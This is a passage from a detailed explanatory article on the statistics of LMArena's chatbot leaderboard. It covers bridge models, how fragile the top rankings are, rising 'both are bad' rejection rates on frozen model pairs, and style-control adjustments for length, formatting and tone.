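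LMArena replied to the criticism in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, promising to explain more clearly how models leave battle mode and to mark the retired ones. It disputed six claims, including some about the testing of unreleased models and the share of open models, but none concerned the retirement simulations. Singh, Nan and colleagues still presented the finding from those simulations in their slides for NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference.

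The reply concedes the complaint about secrecy but doesn't answer the statistical one. Marking retired models is useful because it shows readers which scores rest on old votes, and Arena's changelog now refers readers to a public list of retirements on GitHub. But neither the label nor the reweighting that LMArena added for models with few battles makes an old score current. Giving more weight to votes from 2023 can't show how a model would do on prompts from 2026. A better remedy would be to keep a few dozen old models in a small share of battles permanently. Visitors would sometimes get a poor answer, which is presumably why the site shows its best models more often.

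### Letting strength vary with time

LMArena has published plots of how scores changed over time, for all prompts and for separate categories such as coding and creative writing, with Mixtral's score fixed at 1114. It presented them as a way to study shifts in preference, but added that other factors also affect the scores, above all the votes that people cast later in a conversation after the May 2025 redesign. A change in trend that summer may therefore reflect the new interface rather than a shift in voters' preferences.

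Such plots also change slowly if each point uses all votes up to that date, as the leaderboard's scores do. If a model has 50,000 old votes and 5,000 new ones that alone would put it 40 points lower, its score falls by only about 4 points. Calculating each month's scores from that month's votes alone would show the whole drop, but with much wider margins of error.

A middle way is to let each chatbot's strength change gradually. The usual formula then uses the two chatbots' scores for the month of the battle, and the software estimates each month's scores partly from data in the surrounding months. *Nonparametric Estimation in the Dynamic Bradley-Terry Model* (2020) traces this approach back to 1990s work on sports tournaments, where teams get better and worse over time. Its own method assumes little about how strengths change, and its guarantees hold even when the Bradley–Terry model isn't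 exactly right.

Only the gaps between scores matter in these models, so the votes can't be used to tell whether all the chatbots' scores rose together in a given month. Each month therefore needs its own fixed zero, and the obvious choice is to hold the average score of several frozen models constant. This still relies on the bridge assumption, but only the average of the bridge models has to stay constant, rather than each model's score.

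The method is most useful for finding bad bridge models. A frozen model's curve should be flat because, unlike a football team, the model doesn't change. If the curve bends, the voters, the prompts or the site must have changed in a way that affects this model more than others, which makes it a poor choice for a bridge. Bakshi and colleagues fitted a separate score for each model in each week of the 2023–24 log to check their result about similar models. The extra lopsidedness between versions barely changed (from 1.37 to 1.36), so changes over time don't explain it. They didn't use the weekly scores to study which models had drifted.

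### How firm the top places are

A small lead isn't meaningful even when scores are linked perfectly. In the Tom's Guide table of March 2024, the first three models had 1253, 1251 and 1248 points. By the formula, the first would beat the third in only 50.7% of battles.

Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, tested how few votes such a lead can depend on. They estimated how much each of 57,477 Arena votes affected the gap between two models, removed the most influential ones and recalculated the scores. Removing two votes swapped the first- and second-place models, both versions of GPT-4 Turbo. In those votes, the second-place version had lost to models ranked 43rd and 45th. Upsets like these have the most influence because the Bradley–Terry model lowers a score in proportion to how surprising the loss is.

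In the same test on MT-bench, where experts judged six models on 80 prepared questions, changing the top model required removing 92 of 3,355 votes. Huang and colleagues attribute this greater robustness to the experts and the questions. The small number of models may matter as much, since six models are less likely than 64 to include two that are nearly equal. Professional basketball rankings were almost as fragile as Arena's, even though they involve no amateur judges or vague questions. Removing 17 of 109,892 games changed the top team.

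These are worst cases, in which someone picks the votes that matter. Oyarhoseini and colleagues found that reversing three well-chosen votes also changed first place, but that 30 random changes hardly affected the order of the models. But in *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024) replaced 10% of the same data, or more than 5,000 votes, with random votes, and two of the three models they tested moved by five places.

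Taking margins of error into account makes rankings considerably harder to change. Oyarhoseini and colleagues repeated their test, this time counting one model as overtaking another only if their margins of error no longer overlapped. Across their datasets, this took about 13 times as many changes on average. At one boundary in the Arena data, between 22nd and 23rd place, the number of votes that had to be removed rose from 2 to 19. Because 19 is still a tiny share of the 57,477 votes, the rank spread that Arena prints beside each rank is a better guide than the rank itself, but it isn't guaranteed to hold.

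On the November 2026 leaderboard, the first-place model had 4,262 votes and a 7-point lead. If most of its battles were close, reversing one vote would move its score by roughly 0.16 points, so reversing about 43 votes, or 1% of its total, would erase the lead. A comparison of who came first in two years can therefore depend on a few dozen people. The 245-point rise between 2023 and 2024 doesn't have this weakness. The main risk there is that voters' taste for the bridge models changed during that period.

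## Telling a harsher judge from a worse model

A general rise in voters' standards can show up in how often they press the "both are bad" button, but not in Arena scores, which measure only the gaps between models. In November 2026 Chen and colleagues analyzed 1,260,967 votes on frozen pairs, cast from May 2023 to August 2024, and found that people rejected both answers more and more often although the models hadn't changed. The evidence for that increase is very strong. There is also good, though less conclusive, evidence that stricter judgment caused it rather than a change in what people asked.

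### What a rejection can mean

In the study's model of a vote, a voter rejects both answers when

max(q_A, q_B) < r

Here q_A and q_B are the perceived qualities of the two answers, and r is the voter's threshold. Suppose a voter with a threshold of 5 once picked the better of two cover letters, rated 6 and 4. The voter might later reject both because the threshold has risen to 7. If the threshold is still 5, the voter might reject both after reading more closely, noticing that the better letter names the wrong job, and rating it 4.5. The voter might also ask for something harder, such as a letter that explains a five-year gap in employment, and reject both answers because they rate only 4 and 3.

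Chen and colleagues call voters pickier if they raise their threshold or look more closely at the answers. They treat harder prompts and changes to the models or the site as rival explanations.

In the formula, raising r by one point has exactly the same effect as lowering both qualities by one point, so we can't use the votes alone to tell a stricter voter from a harder prompt that hurts both models equally. To tell them apart, we have to rely on what the log records about the prompts, the models and the site.

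### Comparing each pair with itself

The overall share of rejections is a poor measure of voters' strictness because the models on the site keep improving. Suppose voters reject both answers in 30% of battles between weak models and 10% of battles between strong ones, and that four in five battles are between weak models. The overall share is 26%. If both rates then rise by 10 points, but four in five battles are now between strong models, the overall share falls to 24%. Something like this happened on Arena, where voters rejected both answers in 19.4% of all battles in May 2023 and 20.6% in August 2024, even though the models had become far stronger.

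The study therefore compares each pair only with itself, using this regression:

both bad = α(pair) + β × months + prompt adjustments + error

The outcome is 1 if the voter rejected both answers and 0 otherwise. Each pair of models has its own constant, α, called a fixed effect, which accounts for everything about the two models that stays the same, including how good they are. β is then the average monthly change in the outcome within a pair. The prompt adjustments are optional.

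This works only if the models are frozen. Chen and colleagues counted 33 dated snapshots and 73 models with fixed open weights, and excluded 23 names that could refer to a changing model. They excluded Vicuna, for example, because LMSYS had upgraded it under the same name.

### How much harsher the votes became

Within the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes averaged 17.1% and rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. In the 2024 votes alone, it rose by 1.91 points a month. The standard error of the first estimate is 0.18, which allows for events that affect all votes in a given week. Without that allowance it would be 0.07, so news and changes to the site evidently move the share a good deal from week to week.

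A simpler comparison, which doesn't use a regression, also shows a rise. Fourteen pairs had at least 50 votes both in May–October 2023 and in February–August 2024, and the share rose in every one of them, from 15.5% to 23.3% on average. They include the June version of GPT-4 against Claude 2.0, two of the strongest models of 2023, as well as pairs of small open models. If the pairs were independent, the share would rise in all fourteen by chance about once in 16,000 tries, but they aren't independent because they share models and weeks.

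The size of the rise is less certain than its direction. Chen and colleagues' main estimate is equivalent to about 21 points a year. But when they estimated a separate effect for each month instead of fitting a straight line, the share in August 2024 was 17.8 points above its level in May 2023, a rise of about 1.2 points a month. The share rose by about 1.5 points a month for the fourteen pairs, and by 1.1 for pairs with votes spread over at least six months. The straight line gives most weight to 2024, when voters cast 92% of the votes and the rise was steeper. An estimate of 13 to 18 points a year seems safer.

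### The order of the models in 2024 and in 2023

The extra rejections replaced decisive votes. The share of decisive votes fell by 1.62 points a month, while the share of ordinary ties hardly changed. Among the decisive votes in 2024, the stronger model's share had no trend (0.00 points a month, with a standard error of 0.13). That share would have fallen toward 50% if voters had stopped paying attention, and it would also have fallen if the stronger model in many pairs had become worse without any announcement.

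The formula doesn't guarantee that a higher threshold would leave the stronger model's share of decisive votes unchanged, because the threshold determines which battles end in a choice. Suppose that each model's perceived quality varies across prompts along a bell curve, and that the stronger model gives the better answer two times in three. Raising the threshold enough to increase rejections from 10% to 24%, about the size of the rise in 2024, would then increase that share by roughly one percentage point. The study's margin of error for that period is nearly two points in either direction, so the flat result is consistent with a rising threshold. It is equally consistent with harder prompts, for the reason above.

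The fall in the stronger model's share during 2023 is harder to explain. Rejections had risen by 6.5 points by December, but a higher threshold alone should have raised that share slightly. Perhaps the early voters were better at telling answers apart, or the few early models suited their prompts unusually well. The 2023 data include only about 105,000 votes on frozen pairs, which give little basis for choosing between these explanations. The finding that standards rose while the ranking held therefore applies only to 2024.

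### Harder prompts

Chen and colleagues checked whether changes in the prompts explained the rise by adding the prompt characteristics recorded in the log to the regression. Adjusting for language, code, mathematics and seven difficulty tags reduced the rise from 1.71 points a month to 1.63. Adjusting also for prompt length and whether the conversation had several turns reduced it to 1.57. The rise was positive in each of the seven most common languages, from 1.52 in Japanese to 3.75 in Korean. On easy, single-turn English prompts, where the task has the least room to change, it was 1.30.

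That last figure looks as if harder prompts might explain about a quarter of the rise, but easy prompts also bring fewer rejections to begin with. Dividing each group's monthly rise by its average share gives a fairer comparison:

| Votes on frozen pairs | Average share | Rise per month | Rise relative to average |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 17.1% | 1.71 points | 10% |
| Easy English prompts, one turn | 14.7% | 1.30 points | 9% |
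| Two OpenAI or Anthropic snapshots | 13.0% | 1.41 points | 11% |
| Two open-weight models | 23.2% | 2.12 points | 9% |
| Two models with stable answer length | 11.9% | 1.16 points | 10% |
| Two such models, both dated snapshots | 10.8% | 0.97 points | 9% |

Rejections grew by about a tenth of their average level each month in all these groups. Something that affected the whole site would explain this similarity more easily than problems with particular models or one type of prompt.

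The difficulty tags are crude, though. A request for a short function and a request to repair a large project could get the same tags. To allow for such differences, Chen and colleagues calculated how the trend would change if the unrecorded features of prompts mattered as much as the recorded ones. The result depends on how much of the variation in votes a complete description of the prompts could explain. The recorded features explain about 2%. If a complete description explained 10%, the trend would still be 0.98 points a month, and it would reach zero at 23%. A figure of 23% would be high but not impossible, since there are some questions that almost every model gets wrong.

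Comparing votes on identical prompts would answer the question, but the log contains no text. It flags prompts that many people repeated, and on these the rise was 1.61 points a month, with a standard error of 0.96. This is the only one of the study's 28 main estimates that isn't statistically significant. The mix of repeated prompts can also change over time.

Harder prompts therefore remain the best alternative explanation. People see what newer models can do and start asking for it, so an old model fails at tasks that nobody would have given it a year earlier. These voters have changed what they ask for, but they may still judge any particular answer as they did before.

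### Altered models and a changing site

A company can run a frozen model with new hidden instructions or a lower limit on answer length. Such changes often affect how much the model writes, so Chen and colleagues tracked answer lengths. Only eight of the 40 models they checked passed a strict stability test, including the March and June versions of GPT-4, whose answer lengths changed by about 0.1% a month. Rejections on pairs of length-stable models rose by 1.16 points a month, about the same proportion as elsewhere. This test would not detect a change that made answers worse without changing their length, but to explain the rise, such a change would have had to affect models from many companies at once.

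The interface results are harder to interpret. Fitting a separate constant for each period between the battle page's 56 commits removes any jumps between periods and leaves only the trend within them. That trend is 1.03 points a month (standard error 0.31), about 40% below the main estimate.

Much of what the calculation removes may be unrelated to the interface, because some commits to the page also added new models and most periods lasted only a few days. When only the eleven largest changes define the periods, the trend is 2.61 points a month, well above the main estimate. The last of these periods includes the surge of August 2024, so the surge counts as part of the trend. If no commit fell on the date of the surge, it may also have raised the 1.03 figure. None of the 28 estimates both uses the period constants and leaves out the surge, so that would be a useful calculation for anyone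 with the log.

### The last week of the log

The surge began on 7 August 2024, when the share on frozen pairs jumped by 8.7 points. Leaving out that final week lowers the main estimate only from 1.71 to 1.56 points a month, but it has a larger effect on the total rise. Judging by daily traffic, about two-thirds of the August votes on frozen pairs came from the surge, enough to raise that month's average by five or six points. Without the surge, the total rise since May 2023 would be around 12 points instead of 17.8.

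News coverage from that week suggests why the voting was unusual. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI knocks Gemini off the top of chatbot leaderboard with its new model* (2024) quotes LMSYS as saying that OpenAI's new model had been on the site that week as "anonymous-chatbot" and had collected over 11,000 votes. The newsletter The Rundown AI reported that testers were excited about the mystery model and that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had posted a picture of a strawberry. "Strawberry" was the rumored code name of a secret OpenAI project, and questions about the letters in that word were popular on the site that week.

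Many visitors were probably asking trick questions to try to find the new model. Those who drew two old models instead had good reason to be disappointed, and their disappointment would raise the share of rejections without any lasting change in standards. Visitors also went looking that spring for a model called "gpt2-chatbot", which LMSYS withdrew because of "unexpectedly high traffic", according to Futurism's *Dark Horse*. The log covers that episode too, so a researcher could check whether rejections on frozen pairs rose then and how quickly they fell back.

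The share jumped another 5.0 points when GPT-4o arrived in May 2024. If that jump lasted, the two jumps account for more than half of the total rise by August, although smaller falls at other dates offset some of this. The share also rose in most months without such arrivals, so the trend doesn't depend on these two events. But the rise was less smooth than a single monthly figure suggests.

### New voters or changed voters

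The share of rejections can rise because different people are voting (composition change) or because the same people have become stricter (judge drift). If only the crowd had changed, each person would vote as strictly in 2024 as in 2023. Chen and colleagues tested this by giving each judge identifier its own constant, in addition to the one for each pair. Among identifiers with votes at least a month apart, rejections rose by 1.90 points a month. In the rare cases where the same identifier had judged the same pair more than a month apart, they rose by 2.30 points a month. That estimate uses only 11,642 votes and could plausibly be anywhere from 1.0 to 3.6.

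An identifier is a network address that different people may use over time, so these results don't prove judge drift. If internet providers reassigned addresses so often that every vote under an identifier came from a different person, the trend within identifiers would match the trend among all voters, which is 1.71. The observed 1.90 is close to that, so it is consistent both with individuals becoming stricter and with identifiers not tracking individuals at all.

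Other evidence suggests that identifiers carry some information about who is voting. In the same month, an identifier with at least ten earlier votes was 2.56 points more likely to reject both answers than one with fewer. Random identifiers would show no such difference. Addresses that many people share are probably among the busiest, and the trend was still 1.83 after dropping the busiest 1%. Many individuals probably did vote more harshly over time, though the true figure for one person could differ from 1.90.

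Newcomers also became harsher. Chen and colleagues looked only at the first vote under each identifier and found that the rejection rate for the same pair rose by 1.25 points with each later month of arrival. A first vote in August 2024 was 11.6 points more likely to be a rejection than one in May 2023. Experience on Arena can't explain this, because these voters had none on record. They may have developed higher standards by using other chatbots, or they may have been different kinds of people from the enthusiasts of 2023. Each voter has only one first vote, so this comparison can't separate drift from composition change.

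A cleaner test would show the same people the same stored answers again without telling them. People are inconsistent even over a few days. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same answer only 68% of the time. This kind of inconsistency should flip votes about equally in both directions, whereas drift should flip more of them in one direction. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) shows how to tell the two apart. Two annotators marked examples of a rhetorical habit in research papers as annoying or not, with 80 hidden repeats. One changed a label to "annoying" three times and away from it four times, which looks like noise. The other changed to "annoying" twice and never away from it, and on one set of papers this annotator's rate of "annoying" labels rose from 5.6% to 10.0% between two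 batches labeled on different days. Two changes are far too few to prove drift, but the directions of several hundred changes would be informative.

Even a real change in one person's rating may not mean they have settled on a new standard. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) examined cases in which an annotator gave different scores to the same answer to the same prompt, and classed only one as a genuine preference still taking shape. Most of the others involved people with no firm opinion, opinions formed on the spot, or flaws in the measurement. This noise largely cancels out over a million votes on Arena, but it makes individual voters' histories unreliable.

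### Why standards might rise

Chen and colleagues explain the rise with adaptation-level theory, which the psychologist Harry Helson set out in 1964. People judge a thing against a reference that combines their past experiences of similar things. As those experiences improve, the reference rises and an unchanged thing seems worse. Other psychologists later compared the result to a treadmill, because satisfaction returns to about where it was after conditions improve.

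If a reader's reference is the simple average quality of the chatbot answers they have read, then after 200 answers averaging 5, it is 5. After another 300 answers averaging 8, it is (200 × 5 + 300 × 8) / 500 = 6.8, and an answer worth 6, which would have seemed good before, is now disappointing. A single excellent answer worth 9, read after the first 200, would raise the reference only to 5.02.

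The theory therefore predicts that one battle with a strong model won't noticeably affect the next vote. Arena is a good place to test this because the site chooses the models, so which ones a voter has just seen is partly luck. For every 100 points stronger the better model in the previous battle was, the chance of a rejection fell by 0.11 percentage points, which is indistinguishable from zero. When each identifier was compared only with itself, the chance fell by 0.25 percentage points, so voters were slightly milder after seeing a strong model.

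This is good evidence against an immediate contrast effect. It only weakly supports adaptation-level theory, since the previous battle would also have no influence if prompts had become harder or the crowd of voters had changed. The jumps of May and August 2024 fit a slowly moving reference poorly. Chen and colleagues found that rejections on frozen pairs rose by 7.3 points for every 100-point increase in the average strength of the month's models. But that average rose almost in a straight line, so anything else that grew steadily over those months would show a similar relationship to rejections. The log does not record which models voters used elsewhere.

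The data also can't distinguish a higher threshold from closer scrutiny, but an experiment using answers with planted mistakes could. If people now look more closely, they should find more of the mistakes than people did before, whereas if only their threshold has risen, they should find the same number but reject more of the answers.

### Subtracting the shared change

Whatever its cause, a change that affects all pairs alike can be measured on some pairs and removed from others. Suppose a company wants to know whether its frozen model, M, really became less acceptable. The correction goes like this:

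1. Take all the frozen pairs that don't include M, and estimate how their "both are bad" share changed from month to month, with a constant for each pair.
2. Subtract each month's change from the votes on M's own pairs.
3. Estimate the trend that remains on those pairs.

With invented numbers, it looks like this:

| | January | June | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| M's own pairs | 12% | 20% | +8 points |
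| Frozen pairs without M | 15% | 22% | +7 points |
| M's own pairs, corrected | 12% | 13% | +1 point |

Chen and colleagues tried this on eighteen models with at least 10,000 votes each over at least four months. Before the correction, seventeen had a significant rise in rejections, and a company watching only its own model would have concluded that the model was getting worse. The correction cut the average trend from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. Three models still had a significant rise, and one had a significant fall.

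Because the month effects came from pairs without the model in question, the result is a fair test of whether the change was shared across models. It doesn't identify the cause, since the same subtraction would have worked if everyone had started writing harder prompts or the site had moved a button. This helps someone who only wants to compare models, but it limits what the result can show about the voters.

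Subtracting points also assumes that every pair rises by the same number of points, but the earlier table suggests that pairs rise by about the same proportion. A 7-point correction would be far too large for a very strong pair with a share of 5%. Working with odds avoids this problem. The odds for the reference pairs in the example rose from 0.18 to 0.28, a factor of 1.6. The same factor takes a pair from 5% to about 8%, an expected rise of 3 points.

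### Votes after August 2024

The public log ends in August 2024, but Arena has shown some later figures. AI Engineer's *What Do Models Still Suck At?* (2026), a talk by Peter Gostev of Arena, gives the share of "both are bad" votes in battles between the top 25 models. The share was about 17–20% before the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. It fell to about 12% after OpenAI released the first of these, o1, and was about 9% in early 2026. On difficult software prompts, the share fell from 23.5% in the second quarter of 2024 to 13% in the first quarter of 2026.

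The figures don't show that voters have become easier to please, because the top 25 models of 2026 are much better than those of 2024. The share falls whenever model quality rises faster than voters' threshold. Across the whole site, the two rose at roughly the same rate up to August 2024, and since then the best models seem to have improved faster than the threshold has risen. Gostev thinks that expectations have continued to shift and that people now ask harder questions. Separating these effects would take frozen pairs from 2025 and 2026. The figures also span a new interface and several new filters.

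Chen and colleagues' work is only weeks old, and no reanalysis seems to have appeared. The Polish newspaper report *ChatGPT kiedyś odpowiadał lepiej?* (Rzeczpospolita, 2026) gives the main numbers correctly but says that users had stopped distinguishing better answers from worse ones. The 2024 data contradict this, since voters picked the stronger model as often as before.

One way to extend the work is to use the 140,000 conversations from April to July 2025. LMArena included the full text and the "both are bad" votes, but lists no judge identifier among the main fields. If rejections on frozen pairs were still rising by 1.7 points a month, they should have risen by about 5 points over that period, and a sample this large could reveal such a rise. However, the new interface introduced in May 2025 could also have changed the rejection rate.

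The text also allows a better test. A researcher could ask one group of people today to vote again on a sample of stored battles from 2023 and another from 2025, shown without dates. People who didn't write a prompt may judge the answers differently from its author, but this should affect both samples about equally. If standards rose between 2023 and 2025, the new judges' rejection rate should exceed the original voters' by more on the 2023 battles than on the 2025 ones. Roughly 400 to 800 battles from each year should be enough to detect a difference as large as the one on the fourteen pairs. Harder questions couldn't explain the result, because the new judges would see the same prompts and answers as the original voters.

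### Old labels in training data

Developers use human votes to train reward models, which predict how people will judge an answer and are then used to train chatbots. Whether a vote labels an answer "acceptable" or "not acceptable" depends on how strict voters are at the time. On the fourteen pairs of models, voters would have rejected both answers in 155 of every 1,000 battles in the earlier period and 233 in the later one. At least 78 battles in 1,000 would therefore get a different label because of the date, even with the same two models answering.

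Pooling the years adds noise and can also bias a reward model trained on the labels. Better models arrived while voters were becoming more likely to reject any given pair of answers, so the raw labels show about as many rejections in August 2024 as in May 2023. A reward model trained without the dates could learn that the large improvement in answers between those months made little difference to whether people found them acceptable.

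One version of the method in *Prompt-to-Leaderboard* has a similar weakness. It uses "both are bad" votes to give scores an absolute meaning, by adding an imaginary "bad" model with a strength of zero. Real models with strengths near zero are more likely to get such votes. If voters become stricter, the imaginary model in effect becomes stronger, so a frozen model's score falls even though its answers are the same.

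An AI judge trained to imitate human scores will keep the standards of the period its training data came from. Comparing human scores with a fixed model's scores can still help expose changes in human standards. *Do Reviewers Still Reward Lexical Complexity?* (2026) compared human scores in 124,000 reviews for a machine-learning conference with those of a language model given one fixed prompt. The weight people gave to complex vocabulary changed over time, while the model continued to reward it. Standards can also shift within a single labeling job, and *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) proposes a way to audit labels for changes in a rater's state during the work.

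The simplest precaution is to keep the date with every label. Developers who want a chatbot to satisfy people now can then give recent labels more weight, while those who want a constant standard can estimate month effects on frozen pairs and include them in the reward model. Chen and colleagues also suggest asking voters in every battle both which answer is better and whether each is acceptable. At present, voters don't record which answer was less bad when they press "both are bad", or whether the loser was acceptable when they pick a winner.

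## Adjusting for the style of answers

Voters see how an answer looks before they check what it says. If one year's models write longer answers with more headings than another year's, part of the difference in their scores may come from presentation.

In August 2024 the ranking looked wrong to many users. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, shared sixth place with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, although their everyday experience suggested that Claude was better. In response, LMSYS's *Does style matter?* introduced style control, a version of the ranking that estimates how much length and formatting help an answer win and removes their effect from the models' scores.

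### What the calculation adds

Style control adds four terms to the score gap, much like the corrections for votes from direct chats:

total = gap + c₁ × length + c₂ × headers + c₃ × bold + c₄ × lists

Each feature compares answer A with answer B, and each c is a coefficient that the software estimates from the votes. The software can separate the effect of length from a model's strength because the model's answers vary in length. If model A beats model B more often when A's answers are longer than usual, the calculation attributes the difference to length, but if A wins just as often with short answers, it attributes the wins to A's strength.

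LMSYS measures length in proportion to the two answers:

length = (tokens in A − tokens in B) / (tokens in A + tokens in B)

The length measure is the difference in tokens between two answers divided by their total. Answers of 520 and 500 tokens get 20/1,020, or 0.02. Answers of 40 and 20 tokens get 20/60, or 0.33, because one is twice as long as the other. The software applies the same formula to the counts of headers, bold passages and lists, then rescales each feature so that one unit is one standard deviation, a typical difference between two answers.

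LMSYS published the coefficients for three versions of the calculation. The figures in brackets are the same coefficients in Arena points (one unit is about 174 points).

| Features included | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.249 (43) | 0.031 (5) | 0.024 (4) | 0.019 (3) |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 (19) | 0.044 (8) | 0.056 (10) |
| Length only | 0.267 (46) | – | – | – |

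Between two equally strong models, an answer that is longer by one standard deviation has a 43-point advantage and wins about 56% of the time. Formatting matters much less. Lists seem to add 19 points before adjusting for length but only 5 after, presumably because answers with lists also tend to be long.

### What happened to the ranking

Five models shared sixth place in the ordinary ranking. After the adjustment they stood 4th, 6th, 9th, 11th and 18th, with no new votes. Four of the five are in this table, with two models from elsewhere in the ranking:

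| Model | Ordinary rank | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| chatgpt-4o-latest | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

On hard prompts, GPT-4o-mini fell from 4th to 11th, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 2nd to a tie for 1st. LMSYS wrote that Llama 3.1 405B also rose substantially, but its own figures show no change overall and a one-place rise on hard prompts.

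The adjustment hardly changed the top of the ranking. It did confirm the users' suspicion about the two small models, at least for length and formatting. The changes in rank make the effect look slightly larger than it was, because several models had scores close enough to share a place.

### Emoji and tone

By the spring of 2025, newer models' answers had become noticeably more cheerful. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, published that April, added emoji count and tone to the style adjustment. Grok-3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick fell in the rankings, and the more restrained Claude 3.7 rose.

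Arena measured tone by having Gemini 2.0 Flash read each conversation and assign the chatbot's answers to one of five classes, from very negative to very positive. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. Neutral answers lost to every tone except negative. But very negative answers also beat neutral ones 54% of the time and negative ones 65% of the time. Arena thinks this is probably because some people write prompts like "Roast me" and want the chatbot to do it.

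These percentages don't account for differences between the models. If the newest models were both better and more cheerful, part of the effect of their ability would look like an effect of cheerfulness. The regression is more convincing because it includes the models' strengths, and it also showed a clear advantage for positive answers, even with the formatting terms removed.

Tone is harder to compare across years than length. Anyone who counts the tokens and emoji in an old answer will get the same numbers, but tone labels, like prompt labels, need one fixed classifier for all years.

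### When the adjusted ranking became the default

The style-controlled ranking began as an option beside the ordinary one, and sometime in 2025 it became the ranking visitors see first. Arena's changelog doesn't record the date, so it has to be inferred from indirect evidence.

When LMArena relaunched its site on 27 May 2025, it mentioned style control as a feature but did not call it the default. Cherry AI's *Model Leaderboard*, an automated copy of the ranking from 12 June, still has separate columns for ordinary and style-controlled ranks, and sorts models by ordinary rank. On 26 August LMArena announced that its search ranking would default to ordinary Bradley–Terry scores, which makes sense only if style control was already the default there.

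The switch on the text ranking therefore most likely happened between late May and 26 August 2025. A date before 14 July is more likely, since the changelog starts then and covers changes of method. The June copy doesn't narrow the range much, because it may come from the old version of the site, which stayed online after the relaunch. It's safest to treat the whole summer as a break in the ranking.

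The break is large enough to make a series of published ranks unreliable. In the June copy, one model from xAI was third in the ordinary ranking and eighth in the adjusted one. Someone who recorded its headline rank each month could have seen a five-place fall that was not caused by any change in the voters, the rival models or the model itself.

Scores have the same problem. The leading model in the June copy had 1478 points, while the leader on LMArena's *Leaderboard Overview* in October 2025 had 1451. The best available models almost certainly didn't get worse over the summer. The switch probably explains part of the drop, along with the reweighting of battles in July and the votes now cast later in a conversation.

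The anchor model, Mixtral, can add to the effect because its score is fixed at 1114 in both versions. If the adjustment favors Mixtral because its answers are shorter and plainer than newer models' answers, the newer models' scores fall.

Arena's archive of published leaderboards has separate series with and without style control for the text, vision, search and document rankings. A comparison can avoid the break by staying within one series. The series with style control can't include rankings published before Arena invented the adjustment, so a comparison that starts in 2023 has to use unadjusted scores or calculate new adjusted ones. LMSYS released votes with their style counts in 2024, which makes the new calculation possible for the early period. The archive has no separate series for tone and emoji.

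The search ranking opened on 6 August 2025 and switched to ordinary scores twenty days later, because Arena had noticed that style affected votes on search answers differently from votes on ordinary chat. Arena described the switch as provisional while it studied the matter. Search and text scores from the same day in September 2025 therefore come from different calculations, and a model may rank higher for search than for text without being better at searching.

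### Whether voters' taste for style is stable

The difference between search and chat shows that the coefficients describe people's preferences in a particular setting. The coefficients could also change over time. Someone who liked a long answer with bold headings in 2023 may have read several thousand of them since and may now feel differently about them.

In July 2025 LMArena reported that the coefficients had been "fairly stable" in recent data. That data covered 17 April to 25 July, which is a short time for tastes to change. The finding supports comparisons within 2025 but provides little evidence about the difference between 2023 and 2026.

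There seems to be no later estimate based on new Arena votes. Andy Liu's analysis (2026) is more recent but uses the same votes from 2025. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) found that voters on another arena also preferred longer and more heavily formatted answers. The answer on the left won 20% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens shorter than the other and 67% when it was 2,000 tokens longer. Adjusting for style moved Gemini 2.5 Pro from first to fourth place and GPT-5 Chat from second to first.

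So Arena's voters aren't the only ones who prefer longer answers. But Scale AI measures length by the difference in tokens, while Arena uses a proportion, so comparing the two sets of coefficients can't show whether that preference was getting stronger or weaker.

### One coefficient for all years

Suppose the taste for length does change, and the software fits a single coefficient to the votes of all years. The error in a model's score is then roughly

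error = (true coefficient − fitted coefficient) × length difference × 174

where the length difference is the model's usual lead over its opponents in standard deviations. An error of 0.07 in the coefficient shifts a model whose answers are one standard deviation longer by 0.07 × 174, or about 12 points.

In this invented example, voters cared more about length in 2023 than in 2025, and each year supplies half of the votes:

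| Year | True coefficient | Fitted coefficient | Error for a long-winded model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.32 | 0.25 | +12 points |
| 2025 | 0.18 | 0.25 | −12 points |

If two models are equally good and both give answers one standard deviation longer than their opponents', a model judged only in 2023 scores 24 points higher than one judged only in 2025. That is more than the 21 points that separated first place from fifth on the November 2026 leaderboard.

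The ordinary ranking would have the same 24-point error. Without any adjustment, the older model gets 56 points for its length and the newer one gets 31. A single coefficient subtracts 43 points from both, so the difference between them stays the same. Style control with one coefficient can correct for differences in length between models, but not for changes in voters' taste for length.

If most votes are recent, the error also falls mainly on the old models. If only a tenth of the votes were from 2023, the fitted coefficient would be about 0.19. The 2025 model would lose only 2 points, while the 2023 model would gain 22.

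The remedy is to estimate separate style coefficients for each year while keeping one strength for each model. This adds only four numbers per year, and there are more than enough votes to estimate them. With 20,000 decisive votes, the standard error of the length coefficient is roughly 0.015, so a change of 0.07 between two years would be clear. The conversations LMArena released in 2025 include token and formatting counts, and the 2024 release has similar information, so anyone can make this comparison now.

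This calculation could go wrong because the published coefficients are per standard deviation, and the standard deviation depends on which models are online. If models' answers became more similar in length and the standard deviation fell from 0.30 one year to 0.24 the next, a coefficient of 0.249 would fall to 0.20 even though voters cared about length as much as before. The calculation should therefore divide by the same number in both years. Estimating the coefficients separately for large groups of prompts would also help, since people may want brevity in code and detail in travel advice, and the mix of prompts has changed.

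### Models fitted to the voters

A model's style may be an unintended result of its training, but developers can also deliberately aim for what Arena's voters like. A high score then partly reflects that effort.

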